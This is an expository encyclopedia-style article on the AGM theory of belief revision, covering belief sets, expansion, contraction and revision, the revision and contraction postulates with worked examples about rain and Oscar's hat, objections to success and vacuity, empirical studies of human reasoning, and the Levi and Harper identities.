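# The AGM postulates for belief revision and the epistemic entrenchment ordering

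## Belief sets and the three ways of changing them

In logic and philosophy, the AGM theory describes how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it accepts a new one or gives up an old one. It is named after the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and the logician David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its core is a list of conditions, the AGM postulates, that every rational change of belief must satisfy. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an agent satisfies the postulates exactly when it keeps and drops beliefs according to a ranking, which they called epistemic entrenchment, from the beliefs it would give up most readily to those it would give up last.

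The theory starts from the problem that logic can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which belief to drop. Gärdenfors's 1992 introduction to the subject, *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a database with four entries: all European swans are white; the bird in the trap is a swan; the bird in the trap comes from Sweden; Sweden is part of Europe. A program that draws logical inferences derives from these that the bird in the trap is white, which conflicts with the later discovery that it is black.

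Anyone who accepts this observation must give up at least one of the four entries. Giving up any one of them restores consistency, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over another. Perhaps some European swans are black, or someone mistook another bird for a swan, or the bird came from further away. Hardly anyone would conclude that Sweden lies outside Europe, but that is because people hold this belief very firmly, not because of its logical form.

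An agent that gives up an entry must also decide which of the entry's consequences to keep. The general claim about swans, for example, implied both that all European swans except the one in the trap are white and that all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white. The black bird contradicts neither of these weaker claims, so the agent could keep them after giving up the general one.

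### Sentences, consequences and belief sets

The AGM theory represents beliefs by sentences of a formal language. A sentence is anything in the language that can be true or false, and the language contains "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔) for building longer sentences out of shorter ones. The logic enters through a consequence operator, Cn, a function that takes a set of sentences to everything that follows logically from it. Cn has to include classical propositional logic and to meet three conditions:

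- Every sentence in a set A is also in Cn(A).
- If B contains everything in A, then Cn(B) contains everything in Cn(A).
- Drawing consequences a second time yields nothing new: Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A).

Gärdenfors also assumes that the logic is compact, meaning that whatever follows from an infinite set of sentences already follows from some finite subset of it. Because of the second condition in the list, Cn cannot by itself describe a change of mind. Adding premises never removes consequences, so adding "the bird is not white" to the swan database removes nothing from it.

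A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences, so K = Cn(K). An agent with belief set K accepts the sentences in K, rejects those whose negations are in K, and has no opinion on the rest. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one containing every sentence of the language. A belief set does not record reasons for beliefs, so nothing in K marks "the bird is white" as a conclusion or "Sweden is part of Europe" as a premise.

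Real people's beliefs are not closed under logical consequence. If they were, someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* would also have to believe that Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it, and so on for infinitely many other sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the closure requirement is an idealisation that makes the agent "logically omniscient", and its merit is that it simplifies the logic.

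The American philosopher Isaac Levi offered a reading on which the requirement is also reasonable. A belief set contains what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has drawn the conclusions. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, gives the example of Jones, who believes that Bill is the father of Joe and then learns that Joe and Sue are married. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if the thought has not yet crossed his mind. When he works it out later, his belief set stays the same, but his performance, the degree to which he lives up to his commitments, improves. Levi compares the study of belief change with thermodynamics and the economic theory of consumer demand, which compare equilibria and leave out the path between them. The theory of belief change likewise covers which belief set an agent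 should adopt next, but not how a person gets there.

Levi also wanted the distinction to answer philosophers such as W. V. Quine, for whom beliefs are dispositions to behave in certain ways. If that is right, people do not control their beliefs, and it makes little sense to ask them to justify a change. Levi replied that people do control their commitments. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, finds this reply partly question-begging, because a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment helps to bring about the belief, and Quine's side would deny that it does. The AGM theory needs only the weaker assumption that an agent's beliefs oblige it to accept what follows from them. That may hold even if nobody chooses what to believe, though advice that no one could act on would be of little use.

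### Rain and Oscar's hat

Suppose a language has only two simple sentences, r for "it rains today" and h for "Oscar wears his hat". A possible world assigns true or false to every sentence of the language. The truth values of r and h determine all the others, so there are four possible worlds: rain and a hat (w1), rain and no hat (w2), no rain and a hat (w3), and neither (w4).

The language still has infinitely many sentences, since r, r ∧ r and ¬¬r all count separately. But two sentences that are true in the same worlds are logically equivalent, and four worlds form only sixteen different sets. Up to logical equivalence, then, the language has sixteen sentences. Let the agent believe that it rains and that Oscar wears his hat, so that K = Cn({r, h}). K contains the eight sentences that are true in w1:

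| Sentence | In words | True in |
|---|---|---|
| r ∧ h | It rains and Oscar wears his hat | w1 |
| r | It rains | w1, w2 |
| h | Oscar wears his hat | w1, w3 |
| r ↔ h | Oscar wears his hat if and only if it rains | w1, w4 |
| r ∨ h | It rains or Oscar wears his hat, or both | w1, w2, w3 |
| r → h | If it rains, Oscar wears his hat | w1, w3, w4 |
| h → r | If Oscar wears his hat, it rains | w1, w2, w4 |
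| ⊤ | Any logical truth, such as "it rains or it does not" | all four |

The remaining eight are the negations of these, and K rejects them all.

Gärdenfors describes the worlds where every sentence in a belief set is true as the smallest set that the agent is certain contains the actual world. The more an agent believes, the fewer worlds it leaves open. In the table, K leaves open only w1. An agent that believes r and has no opinion about the hat leaves open w1 and w2, and its belief set Cn({r}) contains four of the sixteen sentences. An agent that believes only logical truths leaves open all four worlds, while the inconsistent belief set contains all sixteen sentences and leaves open no world. In a finite language such as this one, belief sets and sets of worlds correspond one to one, so either can be used to represent the other.

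### Expansion, contraction and revision

The theory distinguishes three kinds of change. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing. Logic alone determines the result: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If the agent that believes only r learns h, expansion changes its belief set from Cn({r}) to K, and its beliefs increase from four to eight. If the agent with belief set K learns ¬r, expansion is useless because it produces the inconsistent set.

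Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p from K, along with whatever else must go with it, and adds nothing. For example, an agent may stop believing that it rains (r) without coming to believe that it is dry. The agent must then also give up r ∧ h, since it implies r. At least one of h and h → r must go too, because together they imply r, and so must at least one of r ∨ h and h → r, for the same reason. Logic determines which sentences cannot be kept together, but not which of them to give up.

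Revision, written K * p, adds p while removing enough old beliefs to stay consistent. Suppose the agent with belief set K looks out of the window and sees that it is not raining. Only three consistent belief sets contain ¬r:

- no rain, and Oscar wears his hat (w3);
- no rain, and Oscar does not wear his hat (w4);
- no rain, and no opinion about the hat (w3 and w4).

Losing as few old beliefs as possible does not determine a single result. This criterion rules out the last of the three, which keeps only r → h and ⊤ from the original eight, but the other two each keep four. The one with the hat on keeps h, r ∨ h, r → h and ⊤, and the one with the hat off keeps r ↔ h, r → h, h → r and ⊤. The criterion would also make the agent form an opinion about the hat regardless of what it believed about Oscar's habits. Gärdenfors remarks more generally that lost information is hard to define in precise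 quantitative terms.

The agent breaks the tie using something besides K. An agent that thinks Oscar puts on his hat because of the rain will conclude that he is bareheaded, while one that saw him leave the house with his hat on will keep h, even though both had the same eight beliefs. The theory represents the difference between them with a complete preorder, which is a transitive ranking that allows ties and in which any two items can be compared. The agent that connects the hat with the rain might rank w1 as most plausible, w4 next, and w2 and w3 tied for last. On learning ¬r, it moves to the most plausible world without rain, which is w4. The agent that saw Oscar leave ranks w3 above w4, so it moves to w3. Epistemic entrenchment is also a complete preorder, but it ranks sentences instead of worlds.

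For this reason, *Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) describes an agent with both a belief set and an ordering. Together these make up the agent's epistemic state, which is everything that determines how it will change its beliefs.

### Where the theory came from

Philosophers had long discussed how scientific theories change and how new evidence should alter probabilities. The narrower question of how to add and remove beliefs took shape in the 1970s, mainly through Levi's work of 1977 and 1980, which introduced many of the problems researchers still study and much of the formal framework they use. William Harper's work from the same period also had a lasting influence. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction, and the Harper identity does the reverse. Levi regarded expansion and contraction as the basic operations and revision as derived from them.

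The AGM theory grew out of two lines of work. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied legal codes, where the problem of contraction arises when a legislature repeals a norm that follows from several others. The legislature has to remove some of those others too, and there is often more than one way to do it. Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences, whose acceptance seems to depend on what one would believe after adding the "if" part to one's beliefs. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson 1985) reports that Gärdenfors brought general postulates to the joint work, while Alchourrón and Makinson brought the study of contractions that keep as large a part of a theory as possible. The paper joined the two through a broader class of contractions.

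Computer scientists had meanwhile run into the same difficulty. A program that stores facts and derives others from them needs a way to handle a new fact that contradicts a derived one. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 recorded which statements supported which, and in 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi proposed giving database entries different priorities.

### What a finite calculus would have to do

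Gärdenfors writes that for a computer scientist the "ultimate solution" would consist of algorithms that compute revisions and contractions for any belief system. He distinguishes these algorithms from the postulates and constructions that the theory offers. The postulates state what a good method must be like. The constructions define a new belief set mathematically, using a ranking or similar device, and he places them on a slightly more general level than algorithms. Theorems show that the methods satisfying the postulates are exactly those that a given construction produces.

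The theory calls revision a function, which can obscure the difference between a construction and an algorithm. A mathematical function only pairs each input with one output, and there may be no algorithm for finding that output.

A finite calculus for belief change would be a procedure that takes a finite description of an epistemic state and a new sentence and, after finitely many steps, returns a finite description of the next state. Each description would have to specify both the belief set, which is infinite, and the ranking. Without a new ranking, the agent could not change its beliefs a second time. The results would also have to satisfy the postulates.

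The example of Oscar's hat comes close to meeting these demands. The list "w1 first, w4 second, w2 and w3 third" describes the whole epistemic state, and it makes the best world without rain easy to find. But the example has no rule for updating the ranking, so after the agent moves to w4, the old list still has w1 on top. Size is a separate problem, since each additional simple sentence doubles the number of worlds, and thirty simple sentences produce more than a billion. In languages with "all" and "some", there may be no general procedure for deciding what follows from what.

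Under Levi's distinction between commitment and performance, the theory need not describe how Jones comes to notice that Bill is Sue's father-in-law. It still needs a finite calculus to determine which commitments Jones has after the change, given the ones he had before and what he has just learned.

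## The eight postulates for revising beliefs

The AGM theory has eight postulates for revision, six basic and two supplementary. They treat revision as a function that takes a belief set K and a sentence p and returns exactly one belief set, K * p. Gärdenfors concedes that requiring a single result is a strong assumption, since an agent's information often doesn't determine one, but he welcomes it from a computational point of view.

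The basic postulates relate the old belief set, the new sentence and the revised belief set. In the table, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in" and ⊆ means "is a subset of".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains all its logical consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only p and what follows from p together with its old beliefs. |
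| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K * p | If the old beliefs do not rule out p, the agent keeps them all. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, then K * p is consistent | The agent does not contradict itself unless the new sentence already does. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q is a logical truth, then K * p = K * q | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. |

Closure requires an agent that believes ¬r and h after a revision to believe ¬r ∧ h as well. In the theory, revising a belief set must produce another belief set. Levi reads closure as requiring only that the agent take on the commitments that come with its new beliefs.

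The success postulate requires an agent who receives p to believe it. This suits the problem the theory addresses, in which the agent is to accept p and must work out what else to change.

Inclusion forbids an agent from adding beliefs that don't follow from its existing beliefs together with the new information. For example, an agent that believes only logical truths and learns that it rains may not also conclude that Oscar wears his hat. The postulate restricts the result only when p is compatible with K. If K contains ¬p, then K + p is the inconsistent set, which contains every sentence, so any result is a subset of it.

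Under vacuity, an agent may not give up beliefs without need. If it believes r, has no opinion about the hat and then learns h, it may not drop r. Gärdenfors argues that information is valuable, so an agent should not lose it unnecessarily, a principle he calls informational economy. Together, vacuity and inclusion make revision the same as expansion whenever p is compatible with K.

Suppose an agent responds to every input by forgetting everything else, so that K * p is always Cn({p}). Only vacuity rules this out, since the agent satisfies the other five basic postulates and both supplementary ones.

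The consistency postulate requires the revised belief set to be consistent unless p is itself a contradiction, in which case success and closure make it inconsistent. The inconsistent set contains every sentence, so an agent that adopted it could no longer tell what it had believed before.

Extensionality requires logically equivalent inputs to produce the same revision. "It is not raining" and "It is not raining, and Oscar either wears his hat or does not" carry the same information, although only the longer sentence mentions Oscar. Gärdenfors holds that the content of the input should determine the revision, whatever its linguistic form.

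### Learning that it does not rain

Suppose again that the agent with belief set K = Cn({r, h}) learns ¬r. Closure allows sixteen candidates for the result, one for each subset of the four possible worlds. Success removes every candidate that leaves open a world with rain, w1 or w2. The four remaining candidates leave open w3 alone, w4 alone, both, or no world. Consistency removes the last of these. The agent may therefore end up with any of the three consistent belief sets found earlier: Cn({¬r ∧ h}) (w3), Cn({¬r ∧ ¬h}) (w4) or Cn({¬r}) (both worlds).

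The other basic postulates rule out none of the three answers. Any answer satisfies inclusion, because K + ¬r is inconsistent and so contains every sentence. Vacuity does not apply, because K rules out ¬r. Extensionality requires only that the agent give the same answer to logically equivalent phrasings of the news, which is possible with any of the three.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule equivalent to the six basic postulates. If K leaves open some worlds where p is true, the agent keeps exactly those. If it leaves open none, the agent may move to any non-empty set of worlds where p is true.

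*Belief Revision and Rational Inference* calls a revision mild when K does not contain ¬p and severe when it does. The basic postulates fully determine the result of every mild revision but leave severe ones almost unconstrained. When the input contradicts K, they permit an agent to keep only the input and its consequences, as with Cn({¬r}) here, even if K contains thousands of beliefs unrelated to the weather. Informational economy motivates the postulates, but they enforce it only in mild revisions.

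### Consistent choices across different inputs

The basic postulates also put almost no limits on how an agent's answers to different inputs that contradict its beliefs relate to each other. Suppose the agent with belief set K learns that it is not both raining and a day when Oscar wears his hat, ¬(r ∧ h). Of the remaining worlds w2, w3 and w4, the agent settles on w3, where it is dry and the hat is on. Suppose also that, if it had learned ¬r instead, it would have settled on w4, where it is dry and the hat is off. Both answers satisfy the basic postulates, but the agent already concludes that it is dry when it learns ¬(r ∧ h), so learning ¬r directly gives it no reason to change its mind about the hat.

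The supplementary postulates exclude such combinations:

- **Superexpansion:** K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q.
- **Subexpansion:** If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q).

Superexpansion and subexpansion compare revising by p ∧ q in one step with revising by p and then expanding by q. Under superexpansion, everything in the one-step result is also in the two-step result. Under subexpansion, everything in the two-step result is also in the one-step result, provided that q is compatible with K * p. Without this proviso, the one-step result would have to be inconsistent whenever K * p ruled out q. Gärdenfors's reason for both postulates is that the smallest change that takes in p and q should be an expansion of K * p whenever possible.

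In the example, p is ¬(r ∧ h) and q is ¬r. Their conjunction is equivalent to ¬r, because on a dry day it cannot be both raining and a hat day. The postulates therefore tie the agent's answer to ¬r to its answer to ¬(r ∧ h):

| Answer to ¬(r ∧ h) | Answer to ¬r | Postulate broken |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hat on | Dry, hat off | Both |
| Dry, no opinion about the hat | Dry, hat on | Superexpansion |
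| Dry, hat on | Dry, no opinion about the hat | Subexpansion |
| Dry, hat on | Dry, hat on | Neither |

Inclusion and vacuity are special cases of the supplementary postulates, as Camargo (2026) notes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*. If K is consistent and p is a logical truth, K * p equals K. Superexpansion then reduces to inclusion, and subexpansion to vacuity. Inclusion and vacuity apply to the original belief set, and the supplementary postulates extend the same rule to every revised belief set.

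The philosopher Hans Rott showed that, given the six basic postulates, superexpansion and subexpansion together are equivalent to a single condition, disjunctive factoring. It requires K * (p ∨ q) to equal K * p, K * q, or their intersection.

Disjunctive factoring is often easier to apply. Suppose the agent would still believe that Oscar wore a hat if it learned that there was no rain, and would still believe that it rained if it learned that Oscar was bareheaded. It now learns only that at least one of these two beliefs is false, ¬r ∨ ¬h. It can give up only the belief in rain (w3), give up only the belief in the hat (w2), or conclude that exactly one belief is false without deciding which (w2 and w3). It cannot conclude that both are false (w4), since neither piece of news would have led it to that conclusion.

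The supplementary postulates have two further consequences. The first, disjunctive overlap, is that if the agent would believe something after learning p and also after learning q, it must believe it after learning p ∨ q. Given the basic postulates, this is equivalent to superexpansion, and *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) lists it as the seventh postulate in superexpansion's place. The second is that K * p and K * q are the same belief set exactly when each contains the other's input. For example, the agent that connects the hat with the rain ends up believing both that the weather is dry and that Oscar is bareheaded whichever of the two it learns, so its belief set is the same either way.

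The supplementary postulates still allow all three answers to ¬r. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that an agent satisfies all eight postulates if it always moves to the most plausible worlds where the new information is true. Such an agent may consider w3 more plausible than w4, less plausible, or equally plausible.

### Objections to success

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates. It requires an agent to believe any sentence it receives, however implausible. If a notorious liar tells someone who is watching the rain that it isn't raining, success requires that person to believe the liar. It also requires an agent that receives a contradiction to believe every sentence of the language.

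One reply is that the example misdescribes the input. The person at the window learns that the liar said it is dry, not that it is dry, and nobody would refuse to believe that the liar said so. In the survey *Belief Revision Theory*, Lin examines this kind of reply in connection with a different postulate and finds it hard to limit how far the reasoning goes. If "it is dry" claims too much to count as information, then perhaps "the liar said that it is dry" does too, and the agent has learned only that the liar uttered certain words. Inputs this cautious would hardly ever contradict one another, so a theory of contradictory inputs would have few cases to cover. The reply also leaves the hard question of whether to believe the liar to the agent's ranking of possible worlds instead of the postulates.

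The alternative is to give up success, as in non-prioritized revision, where the input does not automatically take precedence over what the agent already believes. There are several ways to decide whether to accept the input, but with belief sets the agent must decide before adding it. Adding the input first and then removing whatever is least credible, possibly the input itself, does not work. An agent that believes r and adds ¬r arrives at the same inconsistent set as one that believes h and adds ¬h, so any repair must give them the same beliefs, whatever they believed at the start.

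In David Makinson's screened revision (1997), some sentences are potential core beliefs, which are immune to revision. The agent revises by p only if p is consistent with the core beliefs it actually holds, and it keeps those beliefs when it revises. Suppose the agent can see Oscar's hat, so h is a core belief. If it hears ¬r, it accepts ¬r and must end up in w3, because it may not give up h. If it hears ¬r ∧ ¬h, it changes nothing.

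Credibility-limited revision starts from a set of credible sentences instead. If p is in the set, the agent revises by p in the ordinary way. If not, its beliefs stay the same. Which of the other postulates hold depends on the set. For example, Vacuity fails if the agent refuses to add a sentence that is compatible with its beliefs, because Vacuity requires adding it.

Both methods accept or reject the whole input, which is a drawback when only part of a message is believable. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of it. A function f maps the input p to a sentence f(p), which normally follows from p, and the agent revises by f(p). For example, if an agent can see the hat and hears ¬r ∧ ¬h, f could select ¬r, so that the agent believes that it is dry but not that Oscar is bareheaded. For a fuller overview of such methods, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to the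 2026 book *Non-prioritized Belief Change* by Eduardo Fermé, Marco Garapa and Maurício Reis.

These methods mostly filter the input to an AGM revision and leave the revision itself unchanged. Computing a belief change then requires a fuller description of the agent, because the core beliefs, the credible sentences or the function f also help determine the result.

### Objections to vacuity and subexpansion

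Criticism of vacuity and subexpansion is more fundamental, because it concerns how an agent should choose among beliefs after accepting the input. In the best-known example, an agent believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. It then learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. Both might be Italian or both French, so it gives up its beliefs about their nationalities but still believes that Satie is French. Next it learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, which is compatible with its current beliefs, since Verdi may be French.

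By vacuity, the agent must keep its belief that Satie is French and conclude that all three composers are French. But it might reason that, since the three have turned out to be compatriots, they could all be Italian, so it should no longer be sure that Satie is French. This seems reasonable, but it violates vacuity.

Lin adapted the case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who used it against a condition that amounts to subexpansion, given closure and success. In Stalnaker's version, the agent plans how to respond to two possible pieces of news. If it learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, it will go on believing that Satie is French. If it learns that all three are compatriots, it will leave open whether they are French or Italian. Together, these plans violate subexpansion.

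The disagreement comes from how the agent compares two worlds, one where all three composers are French and one where all three are Italian. In the all-French world the agent was originally wrong only about Verdi, and in the all-Italian world it was wrong about Bizet and Satie. An agent that counts its mistakes ranks the all-French world higher and keeps its belief about Satie, as vacuity requires. The agent in the story ranks one world above another only if its mistakes in the higher world are some, but not all, of its mistakes in the lower one. Neither {Verdi} nor {Bizet, Satie} contains the other, so this agent ranks neither world above the other.

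Treating the all-Italian and all-French worlds as tied would give a different result. The world where only Satie is French is more plausible than the all-Italian world, because in it the agent was wrong only about Bizet. With a tie, the world where only Satie is French would also be more plausible than the all-French one. On learning that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, the agent would then have concluded that both were Italian, instead of leaving the matter open.

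This is an instance of a general result that Lin explains. An agent that ranks all worlds in a complete preorder always satisfies vacuity, but may violate it if the ranking leaves some worlds uncompared. A defender of vacuity therefore has to argue that a rational agent can compare any two worlds. People who reject this can use a weaker list of postulates, which Lin calls P+. It drops vacuity and subexpansion but keeps disjunctive overlap. It also includes a cautious version of subexpansion: if K * p already contains q, then an agent that learns p ∧ q has every belief it would have had after learning p alone.

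Defenders have offered several replies. Camargo holds that, since AGM describes rational revision, revisions that break the postulates are irrational. This would protect the postulates from any counterexample, but it gives no reason to accept them. A more promising reply is that the story leaves too much out. Nobody simply receives the sentence "Verdi and Satie are compatriots". The agent hears it from a music teacher, for example, or infers it from a chart that marks both composers in red, without knowing which country red stands for. If the story included the actual input and the agent's beliefs about its source, the violation might disappear. Lin describes this as the goal of the reply, but nobody has yet shown that the violation disappears for every plausible way of completing the story.

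The same kind of reply works better against another example, from the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon. An agent believes that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If someone tells it that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells it that a book has just been put on the table, it should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along. Yet both pieces of news seem to be the same sentence, "there is a book on the table", and vacuity requires the same conclusion in both cases.

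Adding times to the sentences resolves the puzzle. The agent believes that either the book or the magazine, but not both, was on the table at the earlier time, and that putting down the book does not move the magazine. News that the book is there at the later time is compatible with these beliefs. The beliefs and the news together leave open whether the magazine is there then, so the agent can satisfy vacuity and still suspend judgement. Katsuno and Mendelzon's point still holds for languages that cannot express time. A program that uses such a language needs a different operation, which they call update, when the world changes and not just the agent's information about it.

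Even a defender of vacuity cannot demand it of every agent. Lin imagines an agent that once believed A, learned B, and for no good reason switched from A to ¬A. It remembers this mistake when it learns C, which is compatible with its current beliefs. Vacuity requires it to keep ¬A, but the sensible response is to return to A. Exempting agents that believe they have violated vacuity in the past would exempt nearly everyone. Most of the literature instead takes the postulates to describe a perfectly rational agent, one that has never violated them and never would. Lin accepts this as a working choice but thinks someone still has to explain how such a standard applies to agents that have already made mistakes.

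### Do people follow the postulates?

The postulates describe ideal agents, so people can violate them without refuting them. Experiments can still show whether the postulates resemble the standards people apply. *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning* (Baker, Denny and colleagues, 2020) describes the most direct test, a survey first reported in *Non-Classical Reasoning* (Denny, 2019). The researchers recruited 40 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and used 30 of the responses. Participants answered questions about everyday scenarios and about abstract versions with letters in place of facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with each postulate.

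| Postulate | Everyday scenarios | Letters only |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | 100 | 53 |
| Success | 90 | 77 |
| Subexpansion | 77 | 40 |
| Vacuity | 50 | 57 |
| Consistency | 50 | 37 |
| Superexpansion | 38 | 37 |
| Extensionality | 27 | 40 |
| Inclusion | 23 | 60 |

Baker and colleagues counted a postulate as matching human reasoning if it reached 50 per cent on both kinds of question, which closure, success and vacuity did. They call this threshold arbitrary, and the survey had no control group. If people guessed at yes-or-no questions, about half of their answers would agree with the postulates, and with 30 people a score between roughly a third and two thirds could be due to chance. Most of the scores in the table fall in this range, including both scores for vacuity. The high scores for success are harder to attribute to chance, and they are notable because success is the basic postulate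 that theorists dispute most. The low score for extensionality in everyday scenarios might mean that people care about wording, or only that they did not notice that two sentences were equivalent. In Levi's terms, not noticing would be a failure of performance rather than a different view of their commitments.

How researchers ask the question also seems to matter. Baker (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning*, asked participants to judge each postulate's premises and conclusion separately, and their answers tended to be consistent with the postulates.

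In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of experiments on minimal change. They gave participants general rules and particular facts, followed by information that contradicted what these implied. A participant might read that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, and then learn that this person is concentrating easily. In the first experiment, 62 people explained such contradictions in their own words, and 83 per cent of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed or discarded a rule instead of a fact. In the second, 60 people received ready-made explanations and revised their beliefs in response, and 86 per cent of the revisions changed a rule or more than two statements.

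Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions non-minimal because a rule carries more information than a single fact. They acknowledge that this is not the classical sense of minimality, and the AGM postulates do not give rules priority over facts.

Their third experiment bears more directly on informational economy. Another 60 people saw the rules broken down into specific cases, and 67 per cent of the revisions changed more statements than consistency required. In the simplest problems one change was enough, but people made 2.14 on average. In the most complex, which needed at most two, they made 3.81. These results do not conflict with the postulates, which allow an agent to give up any number of old beliefs when the input contradicts them. Vacuity limits such losses only when the input is compatible with the old beliefs, and all the inputs in these experiments were contradictory. The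 experiments also could not test success, because Vasileiou and colleagues designed them so that participants would accept the new information.

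## Giving up a belief: the contraction postulates and partial meet contraction

An agent sometimes has to give up a belief without replacing it. Someone who finds that their watch has stopped at four o'clock loses their reason to believe it is four, but has not learned that it is some other time. In AGM theory this is a contraction, written K ÷ p.

### The eight postulates for contraction

Contraction, like revision, has six basic postulates and two supplementary ones, and each contraction has exactly one result. These are the basic postulates:

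| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result contains all its logical consequences. |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, then p ∉ K ÷ p | The agent stops believing p. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | The agent gains no beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If the agent does not believe p, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q is a logical truth, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. |
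| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores all the old beliefs. |

Success makes an exception for logical truths because every belief set contains them. Some critics want more exceptions, since an agent may hold other sentences so firmly that nothing could make it give them up. Inclusion is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people usually stop believing something because they have learned something else, and this new belief arguably belongs in the result. The owner of the stopped watch, for example, now believes that it has stopped. A defender of inclusion can answer that the agent adds the new belief in a separate step, and that contraction covers only the removal.

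Recovery is the only basic postulate that limits how much an agent may lose when it gives up p. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, points out that an agent could satisfy the other five by dropping everything except the logical truths whenever it gives up a belief. Recovery excludes this, and is equivalent to requiring the agent to keep p → q for every old belief q, because adding p to K ÷ p restores q exactly when K ÷ p implies p → q.

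Suppose the agent with belief set K = Cn({r, h}) gives up its belief in rain. K leaves open only w1, the world with rain and a hat. By inclusion, the agent may open further worlds but may not close w1. By success, it must open at least one dry world, so it can open w3 (hat on), w4 (hat off) or both. In each case it can also open w2, where it rains and Oscar is bareheaded, which makes six candidates in all. Recovery rules out the three that open w2. If the agent opened w2 and then added r back, it would have no opinion about the hat, which it originally had. Three candidates remain:

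| Result of giving up r | Worlds left open | Sentences kept, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Cn({h}) | w1, w3 | h, r ∨ h, r → h, ⊤ |
| Cn({r ↔ h}) | w1, w4 | r ↔ h, r → h, h → r, ⊤ |
| Cn({r → h}) | w1, w3, w4 | r → h, ⊤ |

The supplementary postulates relate giving up a conjunction to giving up its parts:

- **Conjunctive overlap:** (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q) ⊆ K ÷ (p ∧ q).
- **Conjunctive inclusion:** If p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q), then K ÷ (p ∧ q) ⊆ K ÷ p.

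An agent that gives up p ∧ q has to stop believing p, q or both. Under conjunctive overlap, it keeps any belief that it would keep if it gave up p and also if it gave up q. For example, suppose the agent would keep h if it gave up r, and r if it gave up h. It would still believe r ∨ h in both cases, so it must also keep r ∨ h when it gives up r ∧ h.

Under conjunctive inclusion, an agent that gives up p ∧ q by giving up p may not keep anything it would lose when giving up p alone. Suppose the agent gives up r ∧ h and ends with Cn({h}), so it has dropped r and kept h. It violates the postulate if it would also drop h when asked to give up only r, ending with Cn({r ↔ h}).

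Given the basic postulates, the two supplementary postulates are together equivalent to conjunctive factoring, which requires K ÷ (p ∧ q) to equal K ÷ p, K ÷ q, or their intersection. According to Fermé, the idea is that an agent that prefers one conjunct gives up the other, and an agent that is indifferent keeps only the beliefs that are in both K ÷ p and K ÷ q.

### From contraction to revision and back

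The Levi identity defines revision in two steps: first give up ¬p, then add p.

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The Harper identity defines contraction in terms of revision. When an agent gives up p, it keeps the beliefs that it would still hold after learning ¬p.

K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * ¬p)

Suppose the agent gives up r and keeps only Cn({r ↔ h}), which leaves w1 and w4 open. Adding ¬r rules out w1, so by the Levi identity the agent that learns ¬r moves to w4, where it is dry and Oscar is bareheaded. The revision also determines the contraction, because the sentences true in both w1, the agent's original world, and w4 are exactly those in Cn({r ↔ h}). In the same way, Cn({h}) corresponds to moving to w3, and Cn({r → h}) to leaving both dry worlds open. The three permissible ways of giving up r therefore match the three permissible responses to learning ¬r.

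In general, if an agent's contractions satisfy the six basic postulates for contraction, the revisions defined from them by the Levi identity satisfy the six basic postulates for revision. Conversely, if the revisions satisfy their basic postulates, so do the contractions defined from them by the Harper identity. Among the supplementary postulates, conjunctive overlap corresponds to superexpansion and conjunctive inclusion to subexpansion. Fouillard, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Revision Theory*, proved both directions in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. David Makinson had already shown in 1987 that the two identities are inverses. If a revision is defined from a contraction that satisfies the basic postulates, and a contraction is then defined from that revision, the result is the original contraction.

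This last result depends on recovery. By success, K * ¬p contains ¬p and hence p → q for every q. If q is in K, so is p → q, which is therefore in K ∩ (K * ¬p), as recovery requires. Every contraction that comes from the Harper identity thus satisfies recovery. *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?* adds that, under mild assumptions about the logic, an agent's contractions come from some revision by the Harper identity if and only if they satisfy recovery.

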